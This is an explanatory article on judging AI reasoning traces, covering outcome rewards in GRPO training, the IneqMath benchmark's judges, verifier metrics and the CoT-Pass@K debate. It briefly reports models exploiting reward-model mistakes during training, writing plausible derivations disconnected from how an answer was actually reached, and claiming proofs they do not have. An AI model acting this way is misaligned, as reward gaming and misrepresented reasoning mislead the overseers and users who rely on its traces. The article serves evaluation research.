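# Checking the quality of AI reasoning traces when a correct answer can hide flawed reasoning

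## Why a correct answer does not show correct reasoning

A large language model usually writes out intermediate steps before it answers a problem. These steps are its reasoning trace, which researchers also call a chain of thought (CoT). Developers mostly grade the final answer and not the trace, both when they compare models on benchmarks and when they train them. This is convenient because a program can quickly check a number against an answer key, while judging a derivation requires a person or a model that can follow it.

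A trace can contain errors and still end in the right answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) found a genuine error in 24 of 154 physics solutions with correct answers, and *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a rate of 51.8% on Olympiad-level mathematics. These errors matter to anyone who reads a trace to check an argument or look for misbehaviour. They matter even more in theorem proving, where there may be no final number to check, only the derivation (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*).

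### How training rewards a trace

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. In the older method for language models, a second neural network, called the reward model, predicts how good an output is. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for a version that replaces this network with a program. The program checks whether the answer matches the answer key, or whether the output meets another testable constraint, and returns yes or no.

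The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model had to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. It received one reward for a correct answer and another, equally weighted, for following this format. Neither depended on what the model wrote between the reasoning tags. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward computed from the trace, but it measured only the share of words in the target language.

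DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of responses, and each response i receives a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each response:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes a response's tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. When the reward depends only on the final answer, which is called an outcome reward, every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether it is part of the derivation, a digression or the answer itself.

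DeepSeek-R1 used groups of sixteen answers per question. If four of the sixteen are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is +3.87. The formula therefore gives the most reinforcement to a single correct answer on a question the model otherwise fails, where luck is a plausible explanation for the success.

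At the other extreme, if all sixteen answers are right, every reward equals the mean and there is no learning signal, however much the reasoning steps differ, as *Reasoning Arena* (2026) notes. Later variants of GRPO change parts of the calculation. For example, Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO changes the loss and loosens a limit on the size of updates. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that these variants still rely mainly on the reward for the final outcome.

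### One problem, four traces

Take a small problem. A shop has 6 boxes of 8 pencils. It sells 20 pencils, and customers return 5. How many pencils does it have now? Suppose a model writes four responses:

| | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C | Trace D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 6 × 8 = 48 | 6 × 8 = 46 | 6 × 8 = 46 | 6 × 8 = 48 |
| Step 2 | 48 − 20 = 28 | 46 − 20 = 28 | 46 − 20 = 26 | 48 − 20 = 28 |
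| Step 3 | 28 + 5 = 33 | 28 + 5 = 33 | 26 + 5 = 31 | 28 + 5 = 34 |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Trace A is sound. Trace B makes two errors that cancel, a multiplication result that is two pencils too low and a subtraction that adds two back, so it gets the same reward as A. Trace C makes only the first of these errors and then reasons correctly from the wrong number, and its reward is zero. The false subtraction 46 − 20 = 28 appears only in a rewarded trace, so this round of training makes it more likely. The two good steps at the start of D get −1, which cancels the +1 that the same steps get in A, so this round does not make them more likely. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes both invalid reasoning behind a correct answer and valid steps inside an incorrect response.

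A single group of four traces exaggerates the damage. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that GRPO favours sound traces on average, assuming that sound reasoning reaches right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Many individual traces can still be like B, and *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that an outcome-only signal can reinforce them.

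An alternative is a process reward, which depends on the individual steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews many ways to build one. In the version from *DeepSeekMath*, a trained model scores every step, and the algorithm normalises those scores over all the steps in the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later one. Suppose a perfect scorer gives 1 to each valid step above and 0 to each invalid one. Then the tokens in A's first step get an advantage of +2.12 and those in B's first step get −2.12, which separates A from B as desired.

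In trace C, however, the false multiplication gets an advantage of exactly 0 because two valid steps follow it, and the remaining tokens get positive advantages. A pure process reward, even with a flawless scorer, would therefore not discourage this trace, although it ends in the wrong answer. Real scorers also make mistakes, which *DeepSeek-R1* gives as a reason for avoiding neural reward models in its reasoning training, whether they score outcomes or steps. In large-scale training, the model learns to exploit those mistakes, and retraining the reward models takes computing power. An answer key is much harder to exploit, but it covers only the answer.

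### How wrong reasoning reaches a right answer

Cancelling errors also occur in serious work. One model in Yeadon and colleagues' collection had to derive a quantity from a product of two similar sums. It used the wrong factor in each sum, and both mistakes introduced the same extra term. That term squares to one, so the product was still correct.

A guess is more likely to be correct when there are few options. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which about half the problems ask which relation holds between two expressions: ≤, ≥, =, <, > or none of these. Choosing at random gets 16.7% of these problems right, and always picking the most frequent answer gets 26.0%. GRPO samples a group of responses to each problem, which gives a model several chances to guess correctly. If it picked one of the six options at random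 in each of sixteen responses, it would have about a 95% chance of being right at least once. The text before a correct guess would then get a positive advantage, even if the reasoning in it was flawed.

A model may also have seen the answer before. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of contamination. If the training data included the test questions or near-copies of them, the model can simply retrieve the answer. If it included thousands of questions of the same type, the model can complete a familiar pattern without searching for a solution. In either case, the model can still write a plausible derivation, which may be wrong without affecting the answer.

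A model can also reach a correct answer by generalising from one or a few examples, which Sheng and colleagues call reliance on toy cases. Suppose a question asks how a + b compares with 2√(ab) for positive a and b. A model tries a = b = 1, where the two are equal, then a = 1 and b = 4, where a + b is 5 and 2√(ab) is 4, and correctly concludes that the relation is ≥. But two pairs of numbers don't prove that the relation holds for every other pair, and a model that had tried only the second pair would probably have answered ">", which is wrong.

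Finally, an error may not affect any later step. One problem in Yeadon and colleagues' set asked for the amplitude of a wave after it passed through a slab of material. The model misdescribed the transmitted wave in a way that changes its phase but not its amplitude, so its answer was correct. The error would still mislead a reader who relied on that description, but it is much less worrying than a guessed answer with a derivation made up to support it. A single count of "right answers with flawed reasoning" combines the two, so it helps to check which kinds of error a count includes before drawing conclusions from its size.

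### Four things a good trace might be

"Good reasoning" covers at least four properties, and a method that measures one of them may say nothing about the rest.

A trace is valid if every step is correct, complete if no needed step is missing, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier find that many papers instead call a text faithful when it is logically consistent with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to validity. The answer is recoverable if a reader could work it out from the trace alone.

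The pencil problem is enough to show that a trace can have any one of the four properties without the other three. Each trace below has a different one and precedes the correct answer, 33.

| What the model writes | What actually produced the 33 | Property it has |
|---|---|---|
| "A box holds 8 pencils. The shop sold 20." | Memory of the same puzzle | Valid |
| "6 × 8 = 46. 46 − 20 = 26. 26 + 5 = 31." | Memory of the same puzzle | Complete |
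| "Pencil puzzles always have odd answers a bit above 30, so I'll pick one." | That rule of thumb and a guess | Faithful |
| "6 × 8 = 38. Now take off the 5 returned pencils." | Memory of the same puzzle | Answer recoverable |

Both statements in the top row are true, but they leave out almost everything. The second trace attempts every operation the problem needs but gets the multiplication wrong, which leads a reader to 31. The third accurately describes a bad method. The last contains a false product, subtracts where it should add and leaves out the sale, yet anyone who follows it arrives at 33.

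Unlike the other three, faithfulness cannot be judged from the text alone. The middle column of the table is stipulated, but with a real model a researcher has to intervene, for example by cutting the trace short to see whether the answer changes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can write an easily checked trace that has no causal link to its answer, or depend heavily on a trace too vague to check. The paper measures recoverability, which it calls sufficiency, by removing the stated answer from the trace and asking a second model for the answer, once with the question shown and once without. The trace counts as sufficient if the two replies agree. The paper describes this measure as permissive, since a trace can score well with necessary steps missing.

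Researchers also disagree about whether to count missing steps as errors. One argument for leniency, from Lee and Hockenmaier, is that deleting a step from a correct trace leaves the later steps valid, since they still follow from the question and the earlier steps. The deletion reduces coherence, their term for whether the trace has supplied what each step relies on, but how much a trace must spell out is partly a matter of taste. Yeadon and colleagues do not mark an omitted derivation as an error unless something false follows, while Sheng and colleagues fail a solution for a logical gap. Shao and colleagues give half marks to a proof with sound logic and omitted details, and none to one with a critical gap. The same solution could pass under one scheme, fail under another and get 0.5 under the third, so error rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

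### False starts and false statements

Reasoning models backtrack, so a grader needs a rule for reasoning that a model tries and then abandons. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reflections during training.

Yeadon and colleagues count a false statement as an error even if the model later drops the approach it was part of. Proposing an approach, testing it, finding it inadequate and moving on without using it is exploration, not an error. For example, a model can try conservation of energy and then drop the idea without error, as long as it applied the principle correctly. In the pencil problem, "Should I subtract the 5 returned pencils? No, they come back to the shop" would pass, but "48 − 20 = 18. Wait, that's 28" would not, because the first result is false.

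The second verdict may seem harsh, since the model fixed its own mistake. In a real case of this kind, a model answering a question about quantum channels stated that a certain rank was one, calculated several steps later that it was d, and went on to reach the correct result, but the rule still counts the trace as containing an error. The rule makes grading easier because graders only have to find the earliest false statement, not decide which mistake mattered most. However, it also means that some traces labelled as flawed have a sound final argument. When the annotators discussed their pilot study, they disagreed most about how to treat exploration, so anyone using such labels should expect some inconsistency in these cases.

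### Measuring a verifier

A verifier is whatever judges a trace or a step: a person, a model or a program. It can go wrong in two ways. A false acceptance passes flawed reasoning, and a false alarm rejects sound reasoning. Suppose a verifier judges 100 traces, of which 20 are flawed:

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed traces | 5 (false acceptances) | 15 | 20 |
| Sound traces | 72 | 8 (false alarms) | 80 |

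The verifier catches 15 of 20 flawed traces (75%) and passes 72 of 80 sound ones (90%). Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, is 0.825. Its plain accuracy would be 0.87, but a verifier that passed every trace would score 0.80 on that measure without catching any flawed ones. That verifier's balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as for guessing.

The share of flawed traces caught is also unreliable on its own, because a verifier can raise it by rejecting nearly everything. One model in Yeadon and colleagues' panel caught 97.2% of the flawed traces and would have ranked first on that measure. But it passed only 7.8% of the sound traces, for a balanced accuracy of 0.525.

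Many papers report F1 instead. This is the harmonic mean of precision (of the traces the verifier put in a class, the share that belong there) and recall (of the traces that belong in the class, the share the verifier put there). The score depends on which class is chosen. With "flawed" as the class in the table above, precision is 15/23, recall is 15/20 and F1 is 0.70. With "sound" as the class, the same verifier has a precision of 72/77, a recall of 72/80 and an F1 of 0.92. A verifier that passed every trace would score 0.89 with "sound" as the class, only slightly below the real verifier's 0.92.

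The same choice makes the phrase "false positive" easy to misread. Shao and colleagues use it when a model accepts an invalid proof, while Yeadon and colleagues use it when a monitor flags a sound trace.

How common flawed traces are also matters for training, and the two error rates don't measure it. In the table, 5 of the 77 passed traces, about 6%, are flawed. If half the traces in a batch were flawed and the verifier's error rates stayed the same, about 22% of the traces it passed would be flawed.

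## IneqMath: right answers to inequality problems with unsound steps

Inequality problems usually require a proof, so a program has no final answer to check. IneqMath, a benchmark that Sheng and colleagues released in June 2025, avoids this by rewriting each proof problem as a question with a short answer. Each model gets one score for right answers and another for right answers with sound steps.

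Proofs written in a formal language such as Lean would settle soundness more directly, because a program checks every step. But the best theorem-proving model listed on the IneqMath project page solved only 14.0% of the Lean versions of the benchmark's problems, with 32 attempts at each. The benchmark itself uses ordinary mathematical prose, where its creators expected language models to be stronger.

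### Turning a proof into a question

The test has 104 relation questions and 96 problems that ask for the best constant. In a best-constant problem, the model gets two expressions f and g, with g positive, and must find the largest C for which f ≥ C·g always holds, or the smallest C for which f ≤ C·g always holds. For example, "Prove that a + b ≥ 2√(ab)" becomes "find the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab)", whose answer is 2. Mathematicians at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists wrote new problems for the test to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training.

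One published problem takes five positive numbers a, b, c, d and e that add up to 5. It asks for the smallest C such that this always holds:

abc + bcd + cde + dea + eab ≤ C

If all five numbers are 1, the left side is 5, so C must be at least 5. The hard part is showing that the left side never exceeds 5.

The published solution lets e be the smallest number, which the cyclic symmetry of the expression allows, and rewrites the left side as e(a + c)(b + d) + bc(a + d − e). By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means (AM–GM), a product of non-negative numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The factors (a + c) and (b + d) add up to 5 − e, and the factors b, c and (a + d − e) add up to 5 − 2e. The left side is therefore at most

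e(5 − e)²/4 + (5 − 2e)³/27 = 5 − 5(e − 1)²(e + 8)/108,

which is never more than 5.

OpenAI's o4-mini model also answered 5, but it argued that, by symmetry, all five numbers must be equal at any maximum. That rule is not valid. For example, the expression a²b + b²c + c²a, with a + b + c = 3, has the same kind of symmetry, and it equals 3 when all three numbers are 1 but about 3.73 when a = 1.9, b = 1 and c = 0.1. The shortcut would give the wrong constant there, but on the published problem its answer gets the same mark as the proof's.

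### Five judges

Sheng and colleagues first used a single general-purpose model to assess each solution's answer and steps together. Its verdicts agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. They then divided the work among five judges, each a language model with its own narrow instructions. A solution counts as correct overall only if it passes all five.

| Judge | Model | What it rejects | What it allows |
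|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | GPT-4o mini | Any answer not exactly equal to the key, such as 6.28318530718 for 2π | Equivalent forms, such as √2/2 for 1/√2 |
| Toy cases | o4-mini | A general conclusion drawn from special values or extreme cases | Examples that explore, test equality or refute a claim |
| Logical gaps | o4-mini | Non-trivial claims without justification | Well-known results such as AM–GM without proof |
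| Numerical approximation | o1 | Calculations with rounded values | Easy comparisons, such as √2 with 1.5 |
| Numerical computation | GPT-4.1 mini | False equations between exact numbers | Tiny differences from computer arithmetic |

The computation judge picks out equations that contain only numbers and writes Python code to test them. It is meant for cases like GPT-4o's comparison of a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 with 13/3, for the sides of a triangle with a + b + c = 3. GPT-4o computed (1/2)³ as 1/6 instead of 1/8. This should have given a lower bound of 77/18, which is too small to settle the question. But a second error turned the bound into 79/18, which is above 13/3, and the model chose the right relation.

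On the 80 labelled solutions, the judges' average F1 was 0.93. The final-answer judge scored 1.00, and the four step judges averaged 0.91. The table below shows the underlying counts, worked out from the published percentages. It assumes that the scores treat "sound" as the positive class, which fits the judges' instructions to answer "True" for valid reasoning. "Flawed" means that a solution has the type of flaw that the particular judge looks for.

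| Judge | F1 | Flawed solutions caught | Sound solutions passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy cases | 0.91 | 36 of 42 | 37 of 38 | 0.92 |
| Logical gaps | 0.96 | 38 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 0.96 |
| Numerical approximation | 0.96 | 37 of 39 | 40 of 41 | 0.96 |
| Numerical computation | 0.80 | 10 of 32 | 46 of 47 | 0.65 |

The computation judge therefore missed about two-thirds of the solutions with calculation errors, despite its F1 score of 0.80. In one missed solution, the model added 0.4, 0.0294 and 1.6 and got 3.1294, but the judge never extracted that sum for checking.

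The logical-gap judge did much better, but its misses included a badly flawed solution. The problem asks for the smallest C such that x(x − y)(z − x) ≤ C when x, y and z are between 0 and 1. The solution assumed "without loss of generality" that y = z = 1, found a maximum of 0 and a minimum of −4/27, and answered 4/27. That is the right constant, but the assumption was unjustified, and even under it the maximum of 0 would make C = 0. The judge passed the solution because it showed all the calculus steps.

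The human assessments aren't fully reliable either. In another example, o4-mini had to find the largest lower bound for the same triangle expression, a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3. It showed that a² + b² + c² ≥ 3 and abc ≤ 1, then concluded that the whole expression is at least 3 + 4/3. But an upper bound on abc cannot support a lower bound on the sum. Sheng and colleagues mark this solution as correct and praise its rigour in their expert comment. A second solution that they mark as correct relies on a false identity, whose two sides are 1/3 and 1/18 when every variable is 1. These illustrations may not be among the 80 validation solutions, but if the labels for those solutions contain similar mistakes, a high F1 partly measures agreement with graders who missed the same errors.

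### Results for the models of mid-2025

Sheng and colleagues tested 29 models. xAI's Grok 3 mini had the largest drop: it gave right answers to 71.5% of the problems but passed all five judges on only 6.0%. OpenAI's o1 fell from 62.5% to 8.0%, and GPT-4o from 37.5% to 3.0%.

Logical gaps were the most common flaw, with an average failure rate of 85.0%, followed by toy cases, or unjustified generalisation from examples (59.7%), approximations (26.9%) and miscalculations (6.8%). The miscalculation rate is probably too low, because the judge missed many calculation errors in validation. These rates also cover solutions with wrong answers, so they don't directly show how often right answers came with flawed steps. For some models, though, many right answers must have come from solutions that failed a judge. Grok 3 mini failed the toy-case judge on 76% of the problems and answered 71.5% correctly,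 so at least 47.5% of its solutions reached the right answer but failed that judge. That is at least 66% of its right answers.

Larger models gave more right answers, but their overall accuracy hardly improved. Raising the output limit from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens didn't help o1, whose overall accuracy stayed at 8.0%, and o3 levelled off at around 31%. Models that needed more tokens gained much more. On the IneqMath leaderboard, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens increases its right answers from 7.0% to 68.0% and its overall accuracy from 6.0% to 43.5%. Most of its runs at the lower limit probably ended before it reached an answer. The leaderboard also lists o3 at 37.0% with 40,000 tokens, somewhat higher than in the original experiment.

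### Requiring every judge to agree

A sound solution passes only if all four step judges accept it. If each judge wrongly rejected 5% of sound solutions, independently of the others, only 81% (0.95⁴) would pass. If the judges always wrongly rejected the same solutions, 95% would pass. In the validation data, each judge wrongly rejected just one of about 40 sound solutions, which implies a pass rate of 91% if the errors are independent.

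One mistake in 40 is consistent with a true rate as high as 13% per judge. At that rate, only 57% of sound solutions would pass every judge, and o1's 8.0% would mean that about 14% of its solutions were sound and had right answers. This is still far below its 62.5% answer accuracy, so false alarms of this kind cannot explain most of o1's drop.

False alarms matter more for stronger models. On the leaderboard, GPT-5 gets 66.5% of answers right but has an overall accuracy of 47.0%. If each judge had a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 58% of GPT-5's solutions would be sound, and the gap between right answers and sound solutions would shrink from 19.5 points to about 9. Flags are also less reliable when few solutions are flawed. On *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, the best process reward model ranked steps well overall, but three out of four of its flags in solutions with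 correct answers were false.

The judges divide up the kinds of errors they check for, so a flaw that one judge misses may not be checked by any other. For example, the logical-gap judge is instructed to leave toy cases to the toy-case judge. A jury can provide redundancy if every member assesses the whole proof. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) used such a jury to grade proofs from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Three models scored each proof against the same rubric and reconsidered if they disagreed substantially. The lowest score counted, because language models tend to grade too generously.

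For the proofs by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone gave 66.1% of the marks, while the jury gave 46.4% and the final human review gave 47.0%. GPT-5.4 alone matched the human review at 47.0%, so the jury was no more accurate than its best member, but using the jury didn't require knowing in advance which member was best. The human reviewers could read the jury's explanations, which may have brought their grades closer to the jury's.

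### Errors and matters of style

The problems in IneqMath ask only for a constant or a relation, but the prompt also told every model to solve them with "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps". A bare answer, or one supported by a few examples, doesn't meet that request, so it seems fair to fail a correct answer for a missing step.

Some of the rules are stricter than correctness requires. Sheng and colleagues illustrate the approximation judge with a calculation that uses rounded cosines to get a sum of about 114.7 and concludes that the sum exceeds 114. The judge rejects this calculation, even though the conclusion is correct (the true sum is about 114.63) and bounds on the rounding error would make it rigorous.

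The logical-gap judge treats a false claim and a true claim with missing working as the same kind of fault. One problem asks for the largest C such that (a + 1/a)² + (b + 1/b)² ≥ C for all positive a and b with a + b = 1. o4-mini gave the right value, 25/2, but claimed that symmetry alone forces any minimum to be at a = b, which is false in general. It then said, correctly, that a second-derivative check confirmed the minimum, but left out the working, which is easy to add.

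After criticising its own solution, o4-mini wrote a full proof. That suggests some gaps are steps a model could have written but left out. But the benefit was small across the experiment's 40 problems. One round of self-criticism raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 43% to 48%, or about two more problems.

Graders of full proofs also have to decide how much to forgive. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers university mathematics, lets a proof pass with minor gaps in exposition. In a test of research-level proofs described in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, expert graders accepted proofs with small flaws that looked easy to repair, and some answers were borderline. Dekoninck and colleagues found that small differences in rubric wording were a major source of disagreement between their automated and human grades. Inferring a general result from toy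 cases is harder to dismiss as a matter of style.

### How far the gap has closed

The IneqMath leaderboard has no models released after August 2025, but it already shows a large change:

| Model (token limit) | Right answers | Overall accuracy | Share of right answers with accepted steps | Passed toy-case judge | Passed logical-gap judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini (10,000) | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% | 24.0% | 19.5% |
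| o1 (10,000) | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% | 34.5% | 17.5% |
| Grok 4 (40,000) | 76.0% | 8.0% | 11% | 57.0% | 14.0% |
| o3 (40,000) | 72.0% | 37.0% | 51% | 96.5% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5 (30,000) | 66.5% | 47.0% | 71% | 95.5% | 69.0% |

GPT-5 and o1 have similar answer accuracy, but the judges accepted the steps behind 71% of GPT-5's right answers and only 13% of o1's. GPT-5 rarely generalised from toy cases, and most of its remaining failures were logical gaps, the category where the standard is most open to dispute. Grok 4 had the most right answers of the five models but the lowest pass rate on the check for logical gaps.

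The evidence for newer models comes from other problems. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested leading models on the six proofs of the 2025 USAMO. None scored above 30%, and most scored below 5%. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 contest, according to Dekoninck and colleagues. In a test by the coding-tool company Cline, described in its *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, GPT-5.6 Sol got all 42 points on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and Claude Fable 5 got 41. At this level, the best models now write correct proofs almost as reliably as they find correct answers.

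The gap between final-answer and proof scores lasted longer in other models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on the final-answer contests in Dekoninck and colleagues' collection but 47.0% on the 2026 USAMO proofs, and the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 72.5% and 51.2%. The final-answer contests and the USAMO use different problems, so the difference between the scores doesn't measure the gap as IneqMath does.

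On research mathematics, Dekoninck and colleagues also test whether models claim proofs they don't have, by asking them to prove statements known to be false. In the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in 168 responses. On a separate set of final-answer questions, it presented all 13 of its wrong answers as guesses. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did less well in October, scoring 83.0% on the final-answer questions but 39.8% on the false statements. A model that always admitted it had no proof would score 66.7% on the false statements.

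## CoT-Pass@K: counting a success only when the reasoning is right

IneqMath gives a model one attempt at each problem. Studies of RLVR often allow many attempts, to find out which problems a model can solve at all. Their usual measure is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts ends in the right answer.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used Pass@K to compare models before and after RLVR. In their maths experiments, they started with base models, which have been trained only to predict text. The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark in the study when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RLVR version at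 K = 128.

They concluded that RLVR makes a model find solutions more reliably but doesn't teach it new ways to reason. Two other results supported this conclusion. On AIME 2024 (the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a US contest), the base model also solved nearly all the problems that its RLVR model solved. The base model also gave a high probability to the RLVR model's traces, though this test covered only two problems.

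Wen and colleagues replied that base models often guess. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the trace are right.

### The two formulas

Suppose a model writes G responses to a problem. C of them have the right answer, and D of them have the right answer and a sound trace. Then

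Pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K) / (G choose K)

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things from n. Each fraction is the chance that K responses, drawn at random from the G, include no success.

Suppose a model gives eight responses to a problem, four have the right answer, and one of those four also has a sound trace. There are 28 possible pairs of responses. Six pairs contain no right answer, so Pass@2 is 1 − 6/28 = 0.79. Twenty-one pairs leave out the response with the sound trace, so CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 21/28 = 0.25. At K = 8 both measures equal 1, because a draw of all eight responses must include the sound one. When K equals G, the total number of responses, a single accepted trace gives the problem a score of 1, even if that trace was accepted by mistake.

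### The test on contest problems

Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after DAPO training on 17,000 maths problems. A much smaller model with 8 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each trace three times. The researchers combined the verdicts in three ways, accepting a trace if at least one, most or all were favourable.

The choice of rule can make a large difference. If the judge wrongly accepted a flawed trace 20% of the time, independently on each of three readings, the "any" rule would let through 49% of flawed traces, the majority rule 10% and the "all" rule 1%. But a judge that doesn't recognise a certain kind of error will probably miss it on all three readings.

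On AIME 2024 and 2025, the RLVR model had a clearly higher CoT-Pass@K than the base model at every K up to 1,024. On MATH-500 and AMC23 the difference was small, perhaps because those problems are easy or were in the base model's training data. On Minerva there was no improvement, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the training set, which contained only maths problems with whole-number answers.

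They also published counts for each AIME problem, with a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, and the majority rule. Added up, they give the number of problems on which at least one of 1,024 responses succeeded:

| Contest (30 problems each) | RLVR model, right answer | Base model, right answer | RLVR model, accepted trace | Base model, accepted trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 27 | 26 | 23 | 15 |
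| AIME 2025 | 26 | 23 | 23 | 9 |

On right answers alone the two models are close, at 53 and 49 of the 60 problems. With an accepted trace required, the RLVR model keeps 46 and the base model 24. Individual problems vary a great deal:

| Problem | RLVR model: right answers | of which accepted | Base model: right answers | of which accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 I, no. 2 | 1,016 | 978 | 1 | 0 |
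| 2025 I, no. 9 | 154 | 136 | 160 | 0 |
| 2024 II, no. 11 | 263 | 84 | 266 | 175 |
| 2024 I, no. 15 | 1,010 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 I, no. 5 | 483 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The first two rows are the kind of case Wen and colleagues had in mind. In the second, the models find the right answer about equally often, but only the RLVR model has any accepted traces. In the third, the base model has more accepted traces. In the last two, the RLVR model gets hundreds of right answers with reasoning that the judge nearly always rejects.

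One of the base model's lucky answers contains two errors that cancel. The problem asks for the greatest number that is less than BD² for every rhombus ABCD whose corners lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The answer is 480. The model assumed the rhombus was a square, for which BD² is 960. It then put a corner at (a/2, a/2), where a is the diagonal's length. That point is too far from the origin, which halved the result to 480. In another case, the model wrote a Python program, didn't run it, and stated that its output was 259, which was the right answer.

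### How much guessing explains

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the traces behind correct answers to the hardest problems a model could solve, those where fewer than 5% of its attempts succeeded. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one correct trace for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it had at least one for five of six, excluding an ambiguous case.

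Wen and colleagues' counts differ at the same cut-off. The base model solved 17 of the AIME 2024 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and the judge accepted a trace for only seven of them. Six problems is a small sample, and the two groups may also have applied different standards. RLVR models also guess on their hardest problems. The judge accepted a trace for two of the five problems that DAPO-Qwen-32B rarely solved, and Yue and colleagues found a correct trace for four of six with their own RLVR model.

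*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that manual inspection of a random sample found valid reasoning behind most right answers. This is weaker evidence against guessing than it sounds, because a random sample of right answers comes mostly from problems the model solves often.

Results also conflict in programming, which is a better test because it's hard to pass a set of software tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models again overtook their RLVR versions. Wen and colleagues found that another RLVR model, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of the benchmark LiveCodeBench. Guessing can't explain this disagreement, so the choice of model and training recipe probably matters.

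The dispute is also partly about what counts as new. If none of 1,024 traces is sound, the true rate of sound traces could still be as high as about 0.3%, so a zero on CoT-Pass@1024 doesn't prove that the base model is incapable of the reasoning. Yue and colleagues could say that the base model already had a solution if it produces it once in several thousand attempts, but such a solution is of practically no use to someone without an answer key to pick it out.

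*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a measure, Cover@τ, that discounts lucky correct answers without using a judge. It is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the answers are right. In the AIME 2024 counts above, the RLVR model meets a 10% threshold on 21 of 30 problems and the base model on 8. This is a large gain in reliability, which Yue and colleagues accept, but Cover@τ doesn't check the reasoning in the traces.

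### How far the judge can be trusted

Wen and colleagues manually inspected cases where a model had a few right answers but no accepted trace, and agreed with the judge's rejections. Two larger judges, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, produced similar curves. However, judges can produce similar curves because they miss the same errors.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this by introducing errors into 720 solutions with correct answers. When they changed a single number in the middle of the trace, the 8B judge accepted 92% of the solutions, compared with 90% of the originals. When they instead left the trace alone and replaced the final answer with a wrong one, the judge still accepted 71%. Two larger judges rejected most of the wrong answers but were no better at detecting the changed numbers.

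A single altered number is a mild fault, and the researchers didn't check whether later steps depended on it. The fault in the rhombus solution is much worse, and judges do reject many traces of that kind. In the same audit, one of the larger judges approved 61.6% of the traces with correct answers from Qwen2.5 models and 94.8% of those from newer models.

This creates a bias in the AIME comparison. According to Wen and colleagues, the RLVR model's errors are fewer and subtler than the base model's, so a judge is more likely to miss them. The RLVR model also has many more right answers, which gives the judge more chances to accept a flawed trace. On problem 5 of the 2024 I paper, the model got credit because the judge accepted one trace out of 483. If all 483 were flawed and the judge wrongly accepted 1% of flawed traces, about five would pass.

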